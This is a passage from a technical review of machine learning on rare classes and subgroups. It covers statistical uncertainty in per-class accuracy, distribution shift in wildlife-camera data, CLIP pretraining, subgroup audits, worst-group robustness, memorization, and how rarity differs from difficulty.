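where K is the number of classes and m_min is the number of training examples in the smallest class. This factor is defined only if the smallest class has more than 8K examples. For CIFAR-100-LT that means more than 800, but its smallest class has 5 at a ratio of 100. The theorem therefore does not cover the datasets in the experiments, and the case for CAR rests on its measured accuracy.

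### How uncertain the accuracy of one class is

Rare classes often have few test images as well as few training images, so their measured accuracy is imprecise. If a network's true accuracy on a class is a, the number it gets right out of m independent test images follows a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/m)

For a typical Few class in ImageNet-LT, with a = 0.3 and m = 50, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. The next table gives exact 95% binomial intervals for several results. Each interval excludes the true accuracies for which a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

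| Test images | Correct | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| 50 | 15 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

iNaturalist has three test images per species, which give almost no information about a classifier's accuracy on any one species. Averages over many classes are much more precise. The 136 Few classes of ImageNet-LT have 6,800 test images in total, so an average accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

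Worst-class accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy measurements. If 100 rare classes all have a true accuracy of 30% and 50 test images each, at least one of them will score 14% or less about half the time. At least one will score 6% or less only about 0.3% of the time, so the 6% that Zhu and colleagues measured for Balanced Softmax probably comes from a class that is much harder than average for the network, though its true accuracy may still be above 6%.

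The binomial interval also does not account for differences between training runs. Terven and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks on CIFAR-10-LT, which has 1,000 test images per class, at an imbalance ratio of 200. Accuracy on the Few classes rose by 15.5, 21.2 and 5.3 points in three runs. When a class has only a few dozen training images, the random order of training may strongly affect what the network learns about it.

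### Rare animals in unfamiliar places

High accuracy on rare classes can also depend on test images that closely resemble the training images. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, studied 3.7 million photographs of 48 animal classes from automatic wildlife cameras in North America. More than half of the photographs show domestic cows. Liu and Burghardt limited each class to 100,000 images, cropped the images around the animal and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50.

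Liu and Burghardt's best network used the LDAM loss, which requires larger margins for rare classes. It correctly classified 99.4% of the test images overall and 99.2% of those from the 37 tail classes. Ordinary cross-entropy with the same training schedule did equally well on the tail classes. But the cameras take bursts of photographs, and Liu and Burghardt divided the images at random, so nearly identical pictures of the same animal could be in both the training set and the test set.

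They then tested the network on images of nine tail species from a separate collection, after removing any overlap in place or time. Its accuracy fell to 52.6%, while a network trained with cross-entropy scored 48.3%. The first network's accuracy ranged from 88% for coyotes to 0% for horses and wild turkeys. It labelled 28 of the 63 horses as cows and 19 as red deer. It labelled 193 of the 427 turkeys as "unidentified bird", a class in the training data, and 113 as wild boar.

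Liu and Burghardt blame the failure on both class imbalance and the change in the type of image. Many of the training photographs of horses were blurred or showed only part of the animal, while the new ones included night-time infrared shots and unusual poses. They give sample sizes of 63 for horse and 148 for wild turkey. These may not be training counts, since 63 is also the number of horses in the new test set.

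The change of setting seems to matter more than rarity alone. Accuracy on the seven species other than horses and turkeys was only 61%, compared with 99% for tail classes in the original test. The same network correctly classified only 0.05% of wild boar in images from cameras in Missouri, even though wild boar is one of the five common (head) classes in the training data. The 0% scores show that a network can fail completely on a rare class despite excellent benchmark results, but they do not show how much of the failure comes from having few training images.

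The binomial interval for 0 correct out of 63 runs from 0% to 6%. If the 63 horse images came from ten visits to a camera, and the images from each visit were nearly identical, the upper limit would be about 31%.

### What large-scale pretraining changes

Many current methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify images without any training on a benchmark. It compares each image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a speedboat", and chooses the closest match. Zhang and colleagues' method, CUE, adds a small number of trainable weights to CLIP and fine-tunes them on the long-tailed data. During training it also treats classes related to the correct one as partly correct, to preserve the relationships between classes that CLIP has learned.

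Zhang and colleagues compare CUE with several other methods, including LiVT, which learns only from the benchmark's own images.

| Dataset | Method | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | LiVT | 73.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | CUE | 80.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| Places-LT | LiVT | 48.1% | 40.6% | 27.5% | 40.8% |
| Places-LT | CUE | 50.6% | 52.2% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
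| iNaturalist | LiVT | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| iNaturalist | CUE | 73.4% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 79.6% |

CUE raises accuracy on the Few classes by 32 points on ImageNet-LT and 25 points on Places-LT, while the Many classes gain only 7 and 3 points. On Places-LT, the gap between the two groups disappears. Overall accuracy on iNaturalist rises by only 3.5 points, because the Few classes gain 7 points but the Many classes lose more than 5. Chen and Su found a similar pattern with other fine-tuned models. They attribute it to iNaturalist requiring fine distinctions between more than 8,000 species, whereas the other two benchmarks contain familiar objects and scenes.

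The large gains probably arise because classes that are rare in a benchmark can be common on the web. ImageNet-LT may contain five photographs of an everyday object that appears in thousands of CLIP's training images. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP scores 59.7% on ImageNet-LT and 38.3% on Places-LT without training on either, within 3 points of LiVT on both. Accuracy on the Few classes no longer measures how well a pretrained model learns from a few examples.

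Fine-tuning on imbalanced data can also undo some of what pretraining provides. Zhang and colleagues looked at CIFAR-100-LT images that CLIP classified correctly before it was fine-tuned with an earlier method, LIFT. After fine-tuning, CLIP misclassified many of these images, especially those in rare classes, usually as a related class. CUE raised accuracy on the Few classes from 74.3% with LIFT to 82.0%.

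Pretraining helps less when the new images look very different from those on the web. Chen and Su compared fine-tuned CLIP models with smaller networks trained from scratch on three kinds of medical image. With logit adjustment, fine-tuning raised average accuracy across classes from 65.9% to 72.4% on photographs of skin lesions and from 95.8% to 98.2% on images of blood cells, but lowered it from 24.6% to 20.8% on chest X-rays. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the X-rays with ordinary cross-entropy got 32% right in the Many classes, 1% in the Medium classes and none in the Few classes. Logit adjustment raised accuracy on the Few classes to 11% but halved it on the Many classes.

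### Concept frequency in web data

If pretraining works by supplying more examples, a model should do worse on concepts that are also rare in its pretraining data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues made this argument in their 2024 paper *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. The title refers to a relationship in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If ten times as many examples added 10 points, gaining another 10 would take a hundred times the original number.

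The companies behind many recent models do not publish their training data, so researchers sometimes estimate frequencies indirectly. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) used word counts from books. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL to identify the emotions in short videos, with 45 videos for each of 11 emotions. They scored each emotion by F1, which combines the share of its videos that a model recognizes with the share of the model's predictions of that emotion that are correct. An emotion's score correlated with the frequency of its name in English books at 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. With Chinese books, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75.

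The correlation for Gemini is based on only 11 emotions, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.94. Word counts in books may also differ from the number of relevant images in the training data. Common emotions may also be easier to see, since happiness often comes with a smile, while helplessness has no such obvious sign. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in two specialized video classifiers that do not use language. One, fine-tuned on imbalanced emotion data, had an F1 score of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. Rarity in the fine-tuning data could explain this gap, but so could a difference in difficulty.

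A test with combinations of objects controls for difficulty better. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of concepts appear together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of image-caption pairs that some CLIP models learned from. For concepts a and b, the measure is the pointwise mutual information,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

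Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when two concepts appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In one study, researchers generated images of many concept pairs and tested whether CLIP models could identify what they showed. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest.

The models had more trouble recognizing the same object, such as a broom, in an unusual combination than in a familiar one, so the difficulty of the object cannot fully explain the gap. However, an image generator trained on similar web data may draw unusual combinations less well, which would also make those images harder to recognize.

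## Measured error on rare subgroups and atypical examples

A network can do well on every class and still fail on a rare subgroup within one. Suppose 95% of a class's examples are of a common kind and the network gets 99% of them right. It can then misclassify half of the remaining 5% and still be about 97% accurate on the class. Neither overall accuracy nor per-class accuracy would reveal the problem. Measuring it directly requires subgroup labels, at least in the test data.

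### Audits with labelled subgroups

The best-known audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues report, citing a 2019 follow-up audit, that companies collected more data to reduce these errors and that this often raised overall accuracy as well. This suggests that scarce data was part of the cause, but outside auditors cannot tell what else the companies changed.

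In medicine, a single label often covers several visually distinct conditions. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist label such subgroups in three sets of X-rays. The table shows how well networks detected each subgroup, measured by either the share of cases found or the AUC.

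| Task | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Result on subgroup | Result overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Cervical fractures | 13% | 91.1% found | 98.1% found |
| Hip fractures | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90.0% found | 98.1% found |
| Bone and joint abnormalities | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Bone and joint abnormalities | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |
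| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without a chest drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |

The hip fracture network had an overall AUC of 0.994, but more than half of the fractures it missed were cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone). The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the share of them that the network detects is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%.

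The network's performance on the bone and joint subgroups did not follow rarity. It did best on metal screws and plates, which are rare but obvious. Degenerative joint disease is the most common of the labelled subgroups, but its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases were labelled abnormal in the training data.

The collapsed lung result is the most worrying because the network did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the patient had a chest drain, which is the treatment, and 60% of the time otherwise. Patients without drains were the smaller subgroup, but they also lacked a visible object that usually accompanied the diagnosis in the training data.

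### A rare group with a misleading background

Waterbirds, the most widely used benchmark for rare subgroups, was designed to combine scarcity with a misleading cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. That gives roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

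A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on data with these proportions, but wrong about every bird in the two small groups. The background is also useful to a classifier that uses the bird. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the training images overall, but by 62 to 1 in those with a land background. To minimize its average error, the classifier should therefore call a bird on land a waterbird only if the bird's appearance is at least 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on such a cue and test loss, which implies that using the cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

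The 56 waterbirds on land are therefore both scarce and set against a background that is evidence for the wrong answer. A rare subgroup such as fours with closed tops may only be scarce, so error on Waterbirds does not measure the effect of scarcity alone.

Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men are the smallest group. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and other pairs that contain them are rare. The table compares ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. The group DRO figures are for networks whose training was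 stopped early.

| Dataset | Training examples | In the smallest group | Ordinary: average accuracy | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average accuracy | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The number of examples in a group does not determine its error. CelebA has 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet worst-group accuracy was 19 points lower on CelebA.

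With ordinary training, the networks fitted at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples, so the group's low test accuracy comes from poor generalization. Group DRO did little better on CelebA and MultiNLI when training continued that long. This is because group DRO, like weighting the loss, has little effect once the network fits every training example. It needed early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights to work well, and it requires a group label for every training example.

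Early stopping without group DRO instead lowered worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. After one pass through Waterbirds, an ordinary network was 93.8% accurate on average but 6.7% accurate on the worst group. Training to convergence raised worst-group accuracy to 60%. After the first pass, the network had fitted 7% of the worst group's training examples, so much of its early error came from learning that group slowly.

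### Whether larger models help or harm the worst group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models could have lower average error but higher error on the worst group. They weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, their smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group. As the network got wider, its training error fell to zero and its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 features and a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training examples had errors of at least 42.4%.

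They explain this by how many examples a model has to memorize. A large network can classify Waterbirds images by background and memorize the roughly 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. If it uses the bird's shape instead, it has to memorize every image in which the shape is hard to make out. If there are more than 240 of those, using the background requires less memorization. A small network can't memorize the mismatched images, so it has to use the shape when the loss gives those images a large weight.

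Simulated data supported this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in groups where the cue matched the label, the smaller models had the lowest worst-group error. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the cue or made the groups equal in size, the larger models had the lowest. For large models, discarding majority-group examples worked better than giving the minority more weight. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

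The harm is specific to training with those weights. Without them, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) then studied unweighted training in several families of image and language networks, and found that larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, using a pretrained ResNet-152 instead of a pretrained ResNet-18 lowered worst-group error by about 18%. Among networks trained from scratch, size made little difference.

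In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million weights and found that the benefit of size depends on how the classes are balanced. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12% where they fitted all the training data and up to 40% where they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell as size increased.

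No single method of balancing suited every dataset. Repeating or upweighting examples of the smaller class worked at first on CelebA and on a set of online comments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the small group within the small class. Discarding examples of the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA, but it hurt performance on Waterbirds because it cut the number of landbirds on water from about 180 to about 56.

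These results are compatible. A larger pretrained network has more capacity to memorize exceptions, but it may also have better features for recognizing a bird on any background. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, the larger models only had more random combinations of the same fixed features, so they gained capacity but not better features.

### What one more example is worth

If scarcity causes a subgroup's error, adding examples of it should lower that error. Rolf and colleagues tested this by training models on many different mixtures of two groups. They fitted the loss on group g with the formula

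loss on g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term is the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce, while examples from any group reduce the second. The constant δ_g is the part that more data cannot remove.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 classified photographs by whether their subject moves by air or by land, with animals (birds and horses) as one group and vehicles (planes and cars) as the other. For the 0-1 error, the fit gave σ = 1.9, p = 0.47 and δ = 0.0011 for animals, and σ = 1.6, p = 0.54 and δ = 0.0014 for vehicles. The estimate of τ was almost zero for both, so photographs of one group hardly helped with the other.

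Suppose that animals make up 10% of all inputs and the training set has the same proportions, with 1,000 animals and 9,000 vehicles. The fitted errors are

- animals: 3.61 × 1,000^(−0.47) + 0.0011 ≈ 14.2%
- vehicles: 2.56 × 9,000^(−0.54) + 0.0014 ≈ 2.0%

One more example lowers a group's error by about σ² p n_g^(−p−1), the magnitude of the first term's derivative. This is 0.0066 percentage points for animals and 0.00011 for vehicles. Among a million inputs, 100,000 are animals and 900,000 are vehicles, so an extra animal prevents about 6.6 errors and an extra vehicle about one. Adding an example of the rare group therefore lowers even the average error more than six times as much.

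With 10,000 training examples in total, average error is lowest when about 2,800 of them are animals. Average error then falls from 3.2% to 2.9%, and error on animals falls from 14.2% to 8.8%. Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the groups differ only in how common they are, the training set that minimizes average error gives a rare group at least its share of the population. With two groups and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data.

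The fitted numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the proportions of two genres in a training set of 40,000 reviews. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. The formula also assumes that more data from other groups never does harm, but in a collection of skin images from several studies, leaving out the largest study, whose images were all benign, raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

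Training on more examples from a subgroup does not always improve accuracy on it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They trained each network on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it on sets of a fixed size in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Raising the share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on the subgroup by 0 to 14 percentage points, depending on the subgroup. Accuracy did not improve on older patients' chest X-rays, but it rose by almost 10% on skin images from one source.

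Neither a subgroup's rarity in the first stage of training nor its low initial accuracy predicted how much it gained. For example, patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up less than 20% of the first chest X-ray training set, but adding more images of them did not lower their loss. Alloula and colleagues found that the gain instead correlated with the distance between two subgroups in the network's feature space. If images of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis have similar features, an image from either group is about equally useful for both. They prove a version of this for networks in which only the last layer is retrained.

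However, the first stage of training included every subgroup, so the experiment measures the value of additional examples. The first few examples of a subgroup may be worth much more.

### Atypical examples without group labels

Many rare cases belong to no subgroup that anyone has named. Feldman's theory predicts that networks need to memorize such examples to classify similar ones correctly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this by measuring how much each training image affects each test image. The influence of training image i on test image j is

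P[h(x′_j) = y′_j when training includes i] − P[h(x′_j) = y′_j when training leaves out i]

where h is the trained network and x′_j and y′_j are the test image and its label. The memorization value defined earlier is the influence of a training image on itself.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images, because leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. About 2,800 networks trained on any given image, and about 1,200 did not. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate of memorization for each image, with a standard error of at most 0.02. The researchers did the same with 4,000 networks for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet. The estimates may somewhat overstate memorization on the full dataset because each network trained on fewer images.

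On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization value above 0.25. On ImageNet, 32% of the images had a value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, probably because the memorized images include mislabelled ones as well as useful rare ones.

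The evidence from pairs of images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.3% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.9% | 774 |
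| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.9% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4% and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The affected images account for 2.4 points of the overall drop of 2.5, so the removed images did little for accuracy on other test images. The theory predicts this effect for the only training example of a rare subpopulation.

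Some of the pairs reflect how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorization happens. They took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorization value above 0.25, so most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which had trained on every image. The last-layer overfitting described earlier is a separate effect.

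Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiments on language tasks. They estimated memorization from a single trained network by calculating how the probability of an example's label would change if the example had slightly less weight in training. On a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, removing the 30% with the highest estimates lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The results on two other tasks were similar.

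The memorized sentences were also atypical. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review sentence were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorized tenth of negative sentences and 15% in the least memorized tenth. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, one highly memorized example depended on the fact that an iPod is an mp3 player, and those two terms appeared together only once in the training data.

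Memorization can thus help with rare cases, although it appears to harm the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. It helps in Feldman's model because no general pattern would give the right answer for a rare case. Waterbirds does have a general pattern, since a bird's shape identifies it on any background, but memorizing the exceptions lets the network fit its training data without learning to rely on shape.

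### Privacy and pruning

Differential privacy limits memorization by design, and the limit is strictest for the rarest subgroups. In its pure form, it guarantees that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Adding k examples changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). If a network classifies a subgroup correctly with probability b when it has no training examples from it, then with k examples the probability is at most

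e^(kε) b

Suppose there are 100 classes and, without examples of a subgroup, the network can only guess, so b is 1%. With ε = 1, one example can raise accuracy on the subgroup to at most 2.7%, and three examples to at most 20%. With five or more, the formula sets no limit. A network without the privacy guarantee might learn the subgroup from a single example.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) reported that differentially private training lowered accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others. Feldman and Zhang cite this result as a known example of what their own findings imply. Li, Luo and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) that privacy methods suppress memorization of both noise and valid but atypical examples, and that losing memorization of the atypical examples makes models less fair.

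Pruning, which removes many of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster, has no comparable guarantee. Feldman and Zhang expect it to affect rare subgroups more because a smaller network may be less able to memorize. Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruned image networks could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while losing much more accuracy on a small set of images, many of which were atypical. This fits the prediction but does not show that reduced memorization is the cause, since pruning also changes the features a network uses for common cases.

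### Finding rare subgroups that nobody has labelled

An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but will miss any subgroup not on the list. An expert can also look for patterns in a network's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs a network missed had no chest drain. This works only if the reviewer recognizes the pattern, and a very rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show one.

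Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate part of the search for high-error subgroups. They grouped the test images of one class by their features in the network's last hidden layer, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest error. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so an expert could easily spot the difference. The method failed on bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group.

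Paterson and colleagues look for rarity instead of error. Let c_ij be the number of training examples of class j that activate neuron i in the last hidden layer, and let a_i(x) be 1 if input x activates that neuron and 0 if it does not. If the network assigns x to class j, its commonality score is

Σ_i a_i(x) c_ij / Σ_i c_ij

The score is low if x activates few of the neurons that training examples of the class usually activate. On MNIST, 356 of the 10,000 test images had unusually low scores. The network misclassified 11.2% of them, compared with 0.87% of all test images. These 3.6% of the images accounted for nearly half of the errors. The score was less informative on photographs of cats and dogs, where the error rate was 20.5% on low-scoring images and 10.5% overall.

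Paterson and colleagues showed nine small groups of volunteers the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring images of a class to find out what the low-scoring images had in common. Eight groups noticed the closed, triangular fours. Six noticed that low-scoring sevens more often had a horizontal bar, and six that low-scoring cats were often light-coloured. Counts and random samples from the training data confirmed that all three kinds were rare. But light-coloured cats did not stand out among 25 randomly chosen cats that the network had misclassified, so a subgroup can be rare without being an obvious source of errors.

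Methods based on a network's own features can miss some subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training leads a network to ignore details irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. These differences may still cause errors, even though they barely show in the features. Hospital records often omit them too. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the categories developers have recorded.

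## Separating rarity from difficulty, noise and misleading cues

Besides having fewer examples, rare classes and subgroups may be harder to recognize, have less reliable labels or appear with misleading cues. Each of these could raise their loss even if they were common. To judge how much rarity itself contributes, researchers can look for rare classes with low error and common classes with high error, test what else predicts a class's error, and change one part of the training at a time.

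### Gaps without rarity, and rarity without gaps

Differences in class size cannot cause gaps in accuracy between classes when every class has the same number of training examples. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) measures these gaps as the difference between the highest and lowest recall of any class, where recall is the share of a class's test examples that the network gets right. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between trousers and shirts alone was 26 points. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance*, found that different networks trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 always did worst on the same classes, so chance in a single training run does not explain the gaps. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 could tell flowers from aquatic mammals almost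 perfectly but was much less accurate on some other pairs of classes.

Long-tailed datasets contain such differences in difficulty in addition to any effect of rarity. But equal class sizes don't remove every kind of rarity, since a class with 5,000 images may still include a subgroup of only five.

Some rare classes are also easy. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained on long-tailed data did better on some rare classes than on more common ones. The species photographs of iNaturalist are a more striking case. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of pretrained vision transformer on iNaturalist and on CIFAR-100-LT, with these results:

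| Dataset | Method | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Cross-entropy | 75.5% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist | CAR + ConCutMix | 76.3% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 73.4% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | CAR + ConCutMix | 93.3% | 81.2% | 63.3% |

With cross-entropy, the accuracy gap between Many and Few classes is 40 points on CIFAR-100-LT but less than 4 on iNaturalist. With CAR and ConCutMix, accuracy on iNaturalist is 9 points higher for the rare species (85.40%) than for the common ones. Zhu and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 85.44% for this method. Like their overall figure for Balanced Softmax, it is higher than the accuracy of any group, which an average over the groups can't be, so the group accuracies are better evidence.

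Accuracy on the common species didn't fall as accuracy on the rare ones rose, so a shift of the decision boundary cannot be the whole explanation. The rare species may be easier to classify, perhaps because the common ones have more lookalikes in the dataset. The model may also have trained on similar images during pretraining. These figures do not show that rarity is harmless, because nobody chose at random which species would be rare in iNaturalist. The rare species might do even better with more photographs.

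### What else predicts a class's error

Ma and colleagues propose that networks do better on classes with more diverse features. "Bird", for example, covers more variety than "swan". They call this diversity the semantic scale. To compute it, take the feature vectors of a class's m images, each with d coordinates, and find the variance λ_i along each of their principal directions. The semantic scale is then

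S = ½ Σ_i log₂(1 + d λ_i)

which measures the volume that the features fill. Ma and colleagues also calculate an adjusted version, which is lower for classes whose mean lies close to those of other classes. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with accuracy across the ten classes.

| Training set | Network | Number of examples | Semantic scale | Adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
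| CIFAR-10-LT | ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | ResNet-34 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | ResNet-18 | – | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | ResNet-34 | – | 0.58 | 0.81 |

On the long-tailed data, semantic scale predicts accuracy better than the number of examples does. But the effects of semantic scale and sample size are hard to separate there, because m images can vary in at most m − 1 directions, and Ma and colleagues show that semantic scale rises with the number of images before levelling off. In the balanced data, where every class has the same number of images, the correlation between semantic scale and accuracy is weaker. With only ten classes, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.13 to 0.87. The adjusted correlations are higher, but Ma and colleagues chose the weight given to distance by comparing correlations on these same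 classes.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Generalized Biases of DNNs* (2024) reports lower accuracy on classes whose last-layer features have a higher intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which a class's examples vary. The datasets were balanced, so class size cannot explain the correlation. This seems to conflict with the finding on semantic scale, but the two are compatible because a class can fill a large volume while varying in few directions. With d = 64, a class with a variance of 100 in each of five directions has a semantic scale of 31.6, and a class with a variance of 1 in each of eight directions has a semantic scale of 24.1. By both measures, the first class should have higher accuracy.

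These measures come from the features of a trained network, so the geometry may be a result of the network's difficulty with a class instead of its cause. Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*, avoid this problem by estimating the dimension from the images themselves. They argue that reaching an error of ε on a class with intrinsic dimension d_k takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

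(1/ε)^(d_k)

Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 10% would take 100 examples in two dimensions and 100,000 in five. The argument assumes that the classes do not overlap.

Eser and colleagues tested the idea on classes of equal size, ten from CIFAR-10 and ten of house-number digits. The estimated intrinsic dimensions were much higher for the CIFAR-10 classes. With 100 images per class, a sampling method based on intrinsic dimension reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. The reported uncertainties were 0.8 and 1.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

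The gains were larger on long-tailed data. Weighting the loss by intrinsic dimension, without using the class counts, reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, compared with 71.6% for cross-entropy. Shuffling the dimensions among the classes removed the gain, so it matters which class gets which weight. But the rare classes in this benchmark may happen to have high estimated dimensions, in which case the weights would partly correct for rarity. The estimates are also unreliable for classes with very few images.

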